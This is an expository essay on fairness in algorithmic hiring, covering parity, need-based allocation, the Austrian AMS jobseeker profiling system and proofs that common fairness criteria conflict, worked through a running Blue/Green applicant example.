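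Benjamin Eidelson, also a legal scholar, makes a forward-looking argument. As Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Eidelson shares Hinsch's worry that hiring whoever looks likeliest to succeed reinforces existing inequalities between groups, and thinks it applies even when employers treat no individual unfairly. This seems the stronger argument for parity in hiring, since a job brings income, experience and contacts that help both workers and their children. It doesn't require tracing each applicant's score to a particular wrong.

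Knowing what caused a difference between groups doesn't settle whether employers should equalize rates. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) considered the rule that employers should equalize rates exactly when injustice or faulty measurement explains the difference, and found counterexamples.

The 15 high-scoring Blues who miss out have the most obvious complaint. Each had an estimated 80% chance of doing the job well and lost it to someone with an estimated 20% chance. They may have had nothing to do with the history that justifies the policy. The gains are also uncertain. Of the 15 low-scoring Greens who get offers, 12 would probably not perform well, which could harm their careers and reinforce a manager's prejudice against Greens.

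Parity also does little to determine which people get the jobs. Our employer could pick its 35 Blues and 35 Greens entirely from the low scorers and still have equal rates, with only 14 good hires. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a less extreme case in which an employer selects 60% of male and 60% of female applicants for engineering jobs, yet rejects half of the qualified women. Parity does not reduce inequality within a group either. In the running example, the 20 high-scoring Greens include ten people in hardship. After making offers to all 20, the employer could give the other 15 Green offers entirely to people in hardship or entirely to people who are not, without changing the group rates.

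Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, add that an employer can satisfy group fairness criteria by treating everyone equally badly. In their model of a hiring market, a firm offers a candidate low wages because it expects other firms to do the same. The firm is not prejudiced against her, and she may be as skilled as people who earn more. They conclude that equality should concern relationships between people, including who has power over whom, as well as who gets what.

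These objections count against parity as a complete account of equality. They are weaker against treating unequal selection rates as a warning sign, which is roughly what US regulators do under a guideline called the four-fifths rule.

### A fair chance to become qualified

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished careers open to talents, where anyone may apply and the best qualified get the posts, from fair equality of opportunity. Under the second principle, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. He argued that this matters for more than income, because doing skilled work well is one of the main ways people realize their abilities. People shut out by an unfair start lose that opportunity even if the system makes everyone richer.

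A thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams shows why open competition isn't enough. *Algorithmic Pluralism* retells it with an algorithm as the judge. In a society that gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors, 16-year-olds compete for places in the army, and the algorithm selects whoever will fight best. Its predictions may be perfect, but the warriors' children have had better food, more confidence and years of coaching. Their results reflect talent, effort and upbringing, and no test can separate the three. Some of the coaching may also raise test scores without improving performance in battle.

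Fair opportunity would change the running example before anyone applied. Suppose that worse schools fully explain the Greens' lower base rate, and that better schools had removed the gap. Each group would then have 50 high scorers, giving the employer 100 for 70 posts. The employer could select both groups at equal rates by making 35 offers to each, all to high scorers. It would still expect 56 good hires, and no high scorer would lose out to a low scorer.

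That is an attractive result, but it takes a generation to reach and comes too late for the 200 adults who have already applied. An employer can offer training or recruit in places it used to ignore, but neither makes up for a disadvantaged childhood. Even governments can achieve it only partly. Rawls thought the principle could be only imperfectly carried out as long as families exist, since some parents will always give their children more help and encouragement than others.

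### One test for every employer

Suppose the warrior society did send all its children to the same academies from birth. A child who can't throw a javelin would still have no route to a good life, however gifted she was at writing or building. The legal theorist Joseph Fishkin calls a test like this, which people must pass to reach the opportunities beyond it, a *bottleneck*. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and many opportunities, and if those who fail have no other route. Fishkin proposes opening more routes, so that success doesn't depend on any single test.

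Widely used screening software could become a bottleneck of this kind. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used the same vendor, HireVue. If many employers rely on one system and it underrates someone, she may fail everywhere for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated this with language models that ranked résumés for several firms. If ten firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 6% of people would get no interview. That share was much higher when every firm used the same model. When firms used different models from one company, it was only somewhat higher than when they chose models at random.

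Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the same effect in real applications. Their records came from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games, and covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The vendor's models recommend applicants who score above 0.5. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than expected if the decisions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

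For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections across those firms fitted the pattern expected if each firm decided independently. But the experimenters had made the fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would do badly everywhere even if every employer used its own methods. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from employers sharing a vendor.

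The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by the next, because the first firm's hires have left the pool. Suppose a second employer in the running example has 70 posts and uses the same scores. If it ranks the 130 people who remain, it will hire 70 of them. If it requires a score of at least 0.5, it will hire nobody and leave all 70 posts empty, but that is a different problem from sharing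 an algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is sound about the total number of jobs, but less reassuring about who goes without them, or for how long. They reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same people jobless year after year. The pymetrics data can't settle this, because they record recommendations, not who eventually found work. But the data do show that the same people can repeatedly get unfavorable results at the first stage of screening.

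Randomization is one way to loosen the bottleneck. In simulations by Jain, Creel and Wilson with more than two employers, the share of people whom every employer rejected fell by more than 20% when each employer used a partial lottery that lowered its expected success by about 2%. Firms could also assess different skills, or give applicants another way to show what they can do.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* argues that fairness does not require many different algorithms. It imagines a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. Nearly everyone there has repeated chances, even though one algorithm judges them all by the same standard. Conversely, a hundred different algorithms would do little good if they all chose the same people.

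An employer can't easily tell which situation it is in. A firm whose software rejects people with gaps in their employment history may assume they will find work elsewhere. If its competitors' software also rejects such people, someone who stopped work to care for a child could be turned down by all of them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* therefore proposes that regulators collect data across firms and look for people the whole sector rejects.

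## Need: offers to those who most need work

Ranking by merit doesn't help an applicant whom every employer in a sector has turned down, and a lottery gives her only the same chance as everyone else. Allocating jobs by need may put her first. A person has a claim of need to whatever she must have to reach a basic condition of life, such as being healthy, fed and housed. The claim doesn't depend on whether she has earned it or how she came to lack it.

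*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) defines a person as needing a resource if, without it, she would have less than the minimum everyone should have. This minimum doesn't depend on what others have, so a millionaire among billionaires is not in need. The paper contrasts need with priority, a principle that sets no minimum and gives more moral weight to helping people who have less. An agency with a few places on a support programme could use the minimum to decide who is eligible and priority to decide who comes first.

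### Needs and preferences

A well-paid applicant may want a job more than an unemployed one does. Philosophers who care only about total welfare see no reason to put the unemployed applicant's need ahead of that desire. In *Needs-Based Justice*, Miller recounts an example from one of them, James Griffin, in which a group of scholars need exercise equipment for their health but spend their money on a library extension, which adds more to their welfare. Miller, who defends hiring by merit, objects that treating need as one more part of welfare misses the special urgency of need. The example is also a poor guide to hiring, because the scholars risk only their own health, while an employer who picks the applicant who wants the job more may leave someone else unable to pay the rent.

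Libertarians such as Robert Nozick regard helping the needy as charity. For them, need matters to justice only if it results from a violation of someone's rights, such as a robbery. An employer who agreed could still hire the neediest applicant out of kindness, but rejected applicants could not complain of injustice. Luck egalitarians, who think that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, would help a worker whose factory closed but not one who gambled away his savings. The plain principle of need makes no such distinction, which has the advantage that employers don't have to judge how applicants became poor.

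### Greatest need, proportional shares or triage

Miller thinks three facts about a person in need are relevant when there isn't enough for everyone: how far she is below an acceptable level, how she compares with others, and how much a given resource would improve her position. Rules for distributing by need differ in which of these they use.

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one job. Ana's need is 100 on some scale, and the job would reduce it by 30 points. Ben's need is 60, and the job would reduce it by 40.

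| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | 100 against 60 | Ana gets the job |
| Largest reduction in need | 30 against 40 | Ben gets the job |
| Reduction weighted by initial need | 30 × 100 against 40 × 60 | Ana gets the job |
| Chances in proportion to need | 100 to 60 | Ana has a 62.5% chance, Ben 37.5% |

Putting the greatest need first would favour Ana even if the job barely helped her. Choosing the person whose need would fall most avoids that. It resembles triage in medical emergencies, where doctors first treat the patients they can help with the least resources. Miller accepts that triage is sometimes just, but he rejects reducing total need as a complete principle, because it may do nothing for the people who are worst off. Weighting is a compromise, under which Ben would get the job if it reduced Ana's need by only 20 points. But enough small needs can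 still outweigh a severe one, so the rule could favour curing many headaches over one kidney transplant.

Sharing a good in proportion to need would meet the same fraction of everyone's need. Miller doubts that this is fair, since the neediest person would still have the most unmet need. He once defended equalizing unmet need, but if two patients need an operation and only one can have it, that may mean treating neither. Broome's idea of perfect fairness would similarly leave a single post empty. Miller concludes that no formula captures everything that matters about need. An employer who wants to hire by need therefore has to choose a rule before ranking candidates.

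### Whether anyone needs a job

Miller points out that a society can reward desert with anything, even gold stars, as long as the rewards match what people did. But only certain things can meet a need, so jobs should be allocated by need only if a job is one of those things.

The theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough hold that people have two basic needs, physical health and autonomy (the ability to deliberate and make decisions). Their list of what people require to meet these needs, as given by Kuppler and colleagues, includes food, housing, healthcare, economic security and a safe place to work, but not work itself. A job therefore helps meet these needs only through what it provides, and a dangerous or insecure job may not provide much.

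Most obviously, a job provides income, and most working-age adults have no other route to economic security. A job also affects their social standing. According to relational equality, people need enough to take part in society as equals, free from domination. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes welfare systems that treat paid work as a moral duty and a condition of taking part in society. In such a system, a person with an adequate benefit but no job still lacks something important. The argument from health draws heavily on the work of the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village in the early 1930s after its textile factory had closed. She later argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, contact outside the family and a sense of purpose, and that losing these helps explain why unemployment harms mental health.

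Evidence that an applicant needs work would include low household income, debts, dependants, the risk of losing a home and a long time out of work. But an applicant with debts and three other job offers doesn't need this offer very much. How much an applicant needs an offer depends on what would happen without it, so a screening system built for need could use a target variable such as "would still be out of work in a year if rejected". None of the standard fairness criteria uses this information.

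### Jobs reserved for people in need

A public job guarantee offers work to everyone who asks, so no one has to rank people by need. India's rural employment law of 2005, for example, guaranteed 100 days of paid manual work a year to any rural household whose adults applied for it.

Other schemes reserve a limited number of jobs. Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, funds temporary posts for disadvantaged people in public and non-profit enterprises. These posts normally last up to a year and come with training and social support (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*). The AMS also pays private employers up to two-thirds of the gross wage, and part of their other labour costs, for hiring people who are long-term unemployed or at risk of becoming so. Between 2013 and 2017, an average of only 0.8% of eligible jobseekers were in the temporary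 posts and 1.7% had subsidized wages.

Quotas for disabled workers follow need less closely. Germany requires employers with at least 20 posts to fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy. Disability makes it harder to find work, but it is only a rough sign of hardship. Employers can also fill the quota with the best-qualified disabled applicants rather than the neediest.

### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

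Several countries use statistical models to identify jobseekers who are likely to stay unemployed for a long time, usually to help them early, but Austria planned to give this group less help.

The AMS began work on its system in 2015. Unemployment had risen sharply after the financial crisis, money was short, and the agency thought its programmes were achieving too little for their cost. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists the system's three public aims as more efficient counselling, more effective support, and standardised decisions instead of arbitrary ones.

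The research company Synthesis Forschung built the model, which sorted past jobseekers into groups by 13 characteristics, including gender, age, nationality, education, health, care duties and work history. It used the share of each group that had found work as the predicted chance for new jobseekers with the same characteristics. People with at least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidized work in the next seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the medium group. Under-25s who would have been in the low group were placed in the medium group instead.

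The AMS planned to give the medium group intensive counselling and full access to training and subsidized jobs. It expected the high group to find work anyway. It denied priority to the low group because it believed that expensive programmes did little for people with such poor job prospects. It planned to send them to a cheaper external counselling service instead. Advisers were to make the final decision in each case.

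Critics objected that the model penalized people for the labour market's prejudices. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that a published version had a coefficient of −0.14 for being female, and that care duties lowered only women's scores. The AMS replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That is a reasonable defence of a prediction, but not of how the agency planned to use it. If the agency had given the low group priority, the same coefficient would have raised women's priority.

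Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it would misclassify more than 30% of them. It tended to put women in the high group by mistake, which would also have cost them support. A poor chance of finding work is also not the same as need. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), noted that the system left out debts, housing and addiction.

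Eppel and colleagues tested the agency's reason for passing over the low group. They reconstructed the three groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the system could have influenced who got help. They then compared participants in each programme with similar jobseekers who did not take part. The table shows how many percentage points each programme added to the share in unsubsidized work three years later.

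| Programme | Medium group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training by external providers | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Temporary public and non-profit jobs | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar jobseekers | 18.3 | 23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with those who found unsubsidized work | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The two rows for wage subsidies give upper and lower limits. The upper limit assumes that employers would have filled none of the subsidized jobs without the money, and the lower limit assumes that they would have filled them all. The researchers argue that employers are less likely to hire people from the low group without a subsidy, so the true benefit is probably greater for that group. The difference for temporary jobs is small enough to be due to chance. But the AMS's plan depended on the programmes working clearly better for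 the medium group, and only external training did. For the other programmes, the AMS would have taken help from the people who needed it most without getting more people into work.

The AMS used the system only in a short pilot in autumn 2018. In August 2020, before the planned national launch, the data protection authority banned it for lack of a legal basis. The agency won its appeal, but the supreme administrative court overturned that decision in 2023 and the case went back to the lower court. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the lower court again found for the agency on 1 September 2025, because advisers could overrule the algorithm. By then the AMS had long since deleted the data. Its head said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

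### Seventy offers to seventy people in hardship

In the running example, an employer who hires by need can make an offer to each of the 70 applicants in hardship. Twenty of them scored 0.8 and 50 scored 0.2. The employer can expect 16 good hires from the high scorers and 10 from the low scorers, or 26 in all.

| Rule | Hires in hardship | Good hires | Offers to Blues | Offers to Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
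| Ranking by score | 20 | 56 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal lottery | about 25 | about 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Half the posts reserved for people in hardship | 35 | 47 | 41 | 29 |
| Need first | 70 | 26 | 20 | 50 |

Hiring by need produces fewer good hires than a lottery, because hardship is more common among the Greens, who have lower scores on average. For the same reason, ranking by score selects fewer people in hardship than a lottery does. Hiring by need also gives each group exactly the selection rate that the other group has under ranking by score, although the employer never considers whether an applicant is Blue or Green.

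Each low scorer in hardship who replaces a high scorer reduces the number of good hires by 0.6 on average. Reserving half the posts for people in hardship takes 15 such replacements and results in nine fewer good hires, the same loss as equalizing the groups' rates. Hiring entirely by need takes 50 replacements, which means 30 fewer good hires.

### Cash instead of a job

If the 70 people in hardship mainly need money, income support would meet their need more reliably than a job would. Unlike a job, cash can be divided, and nobody has to perform well to keep it. Of the 70 hired by need, 44 would probably not do the job well, and some of them could soon be unemployed again. Followers of the economist Amartya Sen object more generally that it is paternalistic to decide what people need instead of letting them choose how to use their resources.

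Cash can't replace the standing and daily structure that a job provides, though, and it may do less for someone's future. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2024) found in *Active Labour Market Policies* that employment programmes and intensive vocational training were among the most effective ways to help the long-term unemployed. An employer also can't raise benefits, so if they are too low, the applicant is still in need. These replies support giving some people work as well as money, but they are a stronger case for public or subsidized jobs than for a rule that every firm should hire by need.

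If jobs go to those who most need them, the burden of relieving hardship falls on whichever firm happens to have a vacancy, which seems arbitrary. Colleagues would have to cover for people who can't do the work, and those people's mistakes might harm customers or patients. A wage subsidy would move the financial cost to taxpayers, but it wouldn't protect patients. The case for hiring by need is therefore stronger where poor performance does little harm and training can correct it.

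### Asking about hardship

Applicants may reasonably feel that their debts, health and family troubles are none of an employer's business. An employer who learns about them could also use them to reject people. A public agency is better placed to ask, and it could certify that someone qualifies without telling the employer why. But even an agency's right to process such data can be contested for years, as the Austrian dispute shows.

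People can also exaggerate their need, just as they exaggerate their skills. Official records of unemployment are harder to fake than a claim of hardship in a cover letter, but a rule that rewards a long time out of work gives some people a reason to delay taking a job. India's guarantee offered manual labour at a low wage, which few people with a better option would choose, so the scheme had less reason to check whether applicants were poor. An employer with 70 attractive posts can't rely on this, because people with other good options would apply too.

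### Need as a tie-breaker

An employer can avoid much of the loss in good hires by setting a threshold of competence and using need only to choose among the people above it. This changes nothing in the running example, because there are 70 posts and 70 applicants who scored 0.8. But suppose there were only 50 posts. A lottery among the high scorers would select about 14 of the 20 who are in hardship, while using need as the tie-breaker would select all 20. The employer would expect 40 good hires either way.

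Offering jobs to those who most need work is an attractive alternative to drawing lots near the cut-off. The same person can lose many lotteries, whereas someone who gets a job because of need usually stops being in need, so the next close decision can favour somebody else. The better qualified also have little to complain about, provided the scores really can't separate the candidates.

The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold. Carey's argument that many applicants are good enough for a job suggests setting it at what the work requires, which may be well below the best candidate's score. A lower threshold lets more people benefit from selection by need, but it also means that stronger applicants lose to weaker ones more often. At a threshold of 0.2, everyone in the example qualifies, and the employer again makes 26 good hires.

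## The proof that common fairness criteria conflict

Any rule that uses scores, including one that considers need only above a threshold of competence, depends on whether the scores treat groups fairly. In the running example they appear to, because in each group 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 would perform well. But the Blues who would perform well score 0.68 on average, while the Greens who would perform well average 0.50. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that scores like these can't avoid such discrepancies unless they predict perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

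### Three conditions on a score

In their model, each person is either positive or negative, and the system has access only to the person's features, such as the contents of an application. It sorts people into bins by their features and gives everyone in a bin the same score. It may randomly split people with identical features among several bins. The running example has two bins, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

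The model assumes that the system knows exactly what share of people with any given features are positive. Real systems have to estimate this from limited data, which can create further disparities. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that learning from a finite sample can give two groups unequal results even when a perfect rule exists. The theorem still applies to real systems, because any limit on what a fully informed system can do also applies to a less informed one. It also covers systems that use group membership, since the features may reveal it, and human interviewers who assign scores.

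The first condition, calibration within groups, requires that in each group a share *s* of the people who score *s* be positive. Without this, a score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of good performance for a Blue but 60% for a Green, and an employer who knew that would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

The other two conditions compare people with the same true outcome. Balance for the positive class requires people who would do the job well to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who would do it badly. The idea is that the score people with the same outcome can expect should not depend on their group.

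The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The three conditions are compatible in these two cases. If prediction is perfect, the system can give every positive person a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, it can give everyone the base rate as a score. Those identical scores meet all three conditions, but the employer can't use them to tell who would perform well.

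Equal base rates don't guarantee that a more useful score will pass. Suppose half of the Greens would perform well, like half of the Blues, but nothing in the Greens' applications shows which half. Every Green scores 0.5, while the Blues still score 0.8 or 0.2. The score is calibrated, but the Blues who would perform well average 0.68, while the Greens who would perform well average 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether any informative score passes is computationally hard in general (NP-complete).

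### The proof

Let group *t* have *N*<sub>t</sub> members, of whom *m*<sub>t</sub> are positive, with some members of each kind.

Calibration makes a group's total score equal its number of positives, *m*<sub>t</sub>. If *n* members of the group are in a bin with score *s*, their scores add up to *ns*, and calibration means that *ns* of them are positive. Adding up the bins gives the result for the whole group. In the running example, the Blues' scores add up to 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, and the Greens' to 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32.

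The balance conditions give another expression for the same total. Let *x* be the average score of negative people and *y* the average score of positive people, which must be the same in both groups. The group has *N*<sub>t</sub> − *m*<sub>t</sub> negative members and *m*<sub>t</sub> positive ones, so

(*N*<sub>t</sub> − *m*<sub>t</sub>)*x* + *m*<sub>t</sub>*y* = *m*<sub>t</sub>

This is the equation of a straight line in *x* and *y*, and each group has its own line. Writing *p*<sub>t</sub> for the base rate *m*<sub>t</sub>/*N*<sub>t</sub> and rearranging gives

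*y* = 1 − *x*(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)/*p*<sub>t</sub>

Both lines pass through the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1, and their slopes depend only on the base rates. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies both equations. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at *x* = 0, *y* = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 among negative people means they all score 0, and an average of 1 among positive people means they all score 1. The system therefore predicts perfectly.

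For the Blues and Greens, the equations are 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 and 68*x* + 32*y* = 32. The first gives *y* = 1 − *x*. Substituting this into the second leaves 36*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

The proof uses calibration only to fix each group's total score, so it also works for a score that is wrong in individual bins but right on average for each group. Rush Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that an even weaker condition is enough, because the conflict remains if each group's average score misses its base rate by the same amount (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). An employer therefore can't avoid the conflict by raising everyone's score by the same amount.

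### How the score treats Blues and Greens

The score in the running example is calibrated, so it must violate at least one of the balance conditions, and in fact it violates both. The table also shows what happens when the employer makes offers to the 70 people who score 0.8.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of positive applicants | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negative applicants | 0.32 | 0.24 |
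| True-positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Share of those hired who would perform well | 80% | 80% |

Both kinds of error, rejecting good applicants and making offers to bad ones, favour the Blues. A Green who would be good at the job has a 50% chance of an offer, compared with 80% for an equally good Blue. An applicant who would be bad at the job is more than three times as likely to get an offer if he is Blue.

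Positive Greens have a lower average score than positive Blues because half of them are in the low-scoring bin, compared with a fifth of positive Blues. The employer has not marked anyone down for being Green. The 16 positive Greens in that bin have applications that look like those of 64 Greens who would not perform well. If the employer raised the scores of all the low-scoring Greens to help these 16, it would overstate the prospects of the other 64, and the score would no longer be calibrated.

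### Chouldechova's identity for yes-or-no decisions

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions such as job offers, independently of Kleinberg and colleagues. It used predictive parity instead of calibration. Predictive parity requires each group to have the same *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of selected people who are positive.

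Her result follows from counting the false positives for each true positive in two ways. Among the people selected, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. If 80% of hires are good, for example, there is one bad hire for every four good ones. The same ratio also follows from the error rates. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, there are FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* false positives and TPR × *pN* true positives, where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for FPR gives

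FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For the Blues this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for the Greens it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06, as in the table.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the equation implies that their FPRs differ, unless the decisions produce no false positives or no true positives. The difference can be large. If 80% of the Greens hired must be good, then to give bad Greens the same 20% chance of an offer as bad Blues, the employer would have to hire 170% of the good Greens, which is impossible.

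*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the same conflict from the other direction. In its hypothetical example, an algorithm predicts whether 1,000 women will succeed or fail on parole, and misclassifies 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail. To create the figures for men, the paper doubles the number who fail and keeps the number who succeed the same. The error rates stay at 40%, but 57% of the men predicted to succeed fail, compared with 40% of the women. A prediction of success is less reliable for men because more of them fail.

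Chouldechova describes three ways to choose among the criteria. A decision-maker can keep predictive parity and equalize only the false-positive rates, keep predictive parity and equalize only the true-positive rates, or give up predictive parity and equalize both rates. Our employer could equalize the true-positive rates at 50% by hiring all 20 high-scoring Greens and about 31 of the high-scoring Blues. But this would leave 19 posts empty, and bad Blues would still be twice as likely as bad Greens to get an offer.

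If the employer gives up predictive parity, it can fill every post. Its best option with 70 offers then has a true-positive rate of about 57% and a false-positive rate of about 20% in both groups. It would make offers to all 20 high-scoring Greens, about 12 low-scoring Greens, 35 high-scoring Blues and three or four low-scoring Blues. It could expect 47 good hires instead of 56. About 75% of the Blues hired would be good, compared with only 58% of the Greens. Oddly, a few low-scoring Blues would get offers while 15 high-scoring Blues would not. This happens because the score distinguishes good from bad applicants less well among Greens, so the employer can equalize the error rates only by ignoring some of what it knows about Blues.

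Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because scores above the cut-off may be distributed differently in each group. If half of the Blues above the cut-off scored 0.95, a larger share of Blue hires would turn out well, even though every score was accurate. Calibration and predictive parity coincide in the running example only because everyone above the cut-off has the same score.

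### When the conditions hold only roughly

An employer might accept small departures from the three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which each equality may be off by a proportion *ε*. If the three conditions hold to within *ε*, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(*ε*), or positive people in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*), where

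*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

This function shrinks to 0 as *ε* does, so a score can nearly meet all the conditions only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. With a tolerance of 1%, for example, *f* is about 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by 0.18, which is more than *f*, so positive applicants in both groups would need an average score of at least 0.895. Their averages are 0.68 and 0.50.

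The bound quickly becomes weak, however. Once the tolerance exceeds 2.25%, *f* is larger than 0.18 and the theorem no longer restricts this example at all. Matsui Smola and Smola obtain a sharper result from an exact equation. For a calibrated score, with B and G standing for Blue and Green,

(*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>G</sub>)(1 − *y*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>) = *p*<sub>G</sub>(*y*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>G</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>G</sub>)(*x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>G</sub>)

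The left side multiplies the gap in base rates by how far the Blues' scores are from perfect. The right side is a weighted average of the two violations of balance, one between the groups' positive members and the other between their negative members. In the running example, the left side is 0.18 × 0.64 and the right side is 0.32 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.085, and both come to 0.115.

This equation is more useful to an employer than the impossibility result alone because it gives the size of the conflict. If the base rates differed by only two percentage points and the Blues' scores were unchanged, the average violation would be about 0.013, which few applicants would notice. Better prediction would also reduce the violation. If positive Blues scored 0.9 on average and negative Blues 0.1, it would fall to 0.036 even with the original base rates.

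### Any two of three criteria

Statistical parity creates further conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that when base rates differ, it is incompatible with calibration and also with the two balance conditions taken together. Matsui Smola and Smola extend results from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan to give exact conditions for each pair of the three main criteria, stated for the whole distribution of scores:

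- Independence, a strict form of statistical parity, requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups.
- Separation, a strict form of equal error rates, requires the same distribution among the positive members of both groups, and likewise among the negative members.
- Sufficiency requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be positive whichever group they belong to. Calibration is the special case in which that likelihood equals the score.

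If the two groups' base rates differ and neither is 0 or 1, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Under sufficiency, people with the same score have the same chance of being positive, whichever group they belong to. Under independence, both groups have the same mix of scores. Together, these conditions would give both groups the same base rate, which contradicts the assumption that the base rates differ.

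If two groups have different proportions of good applicants, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it is useless for telling good applicants from bad ones. At any cut-off, a group's selection rate is FPR + *p*(TPR − FPR), where *p* is the proportion of good applicants in the group. Separation requires TPR and FPR to be the same in both groups. Since *p* differs, the selection rates can then be equal, as independence requires, only if TPR equals FPR, which means good and bad applicants have the same chance of passing. Because this holds at every cut-off, the score carries no information about which applicants are good.

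A score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it is perfect, meaning that it distinguishes positive from negative people without error. Replacing each value of the score with the share of people at that value who are positive gives a calibrated score that still satisfies separation, so the earlier proof applies. A perfect original score can use values other than 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for every positive person and 0.3 for every negative one.

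These results depend on the strict definitions. For example, statistical parity can hold alongside predictive parity. If there were only 40 posts, the employer could hire 20 high scorers from each group. The selection rate would be 20% in both groups, and 80% of the people hired from each would perform well. Sufficiency fails for these decisions because it also applies to the people rejected, and about 43% of the rejected Blues would have performed well, compared with only 20% of the rejected Greens.

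The criteria also differ in what an employer must know to check them. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that measuring equal error rates requires knowing people's true outcomes, while measuring statistical parity doesn't. This is a serious problem in hiring, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

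### The dispute over employment tests

Researchers found much of this half a century before the work on algorithms. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment and in federally funded education. People immediately asked whether the tests that employers and universities used were discriminatory.

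In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of being hired. Ranking by score in the running example is fair by this definition, at least if the scores are those probabilities of success. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed a related criterion for tests. A single line, fitted to everyone's data, predicts later performance from the test score. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts lower performance than the group's members achieve. Cleary compared college grades with scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, at three state-supported institutions and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

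Critics objected that Cleary's criterion ignored the different error rates between groups with different base rates. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In the running example, ranking by score gives 50 offers to the Blues, who have 50 good applicants, but only 20 to the Greens, who have 32. Thorndike's rule would give about 43 of the 70 offers to the Blues and 27 to the Greens.

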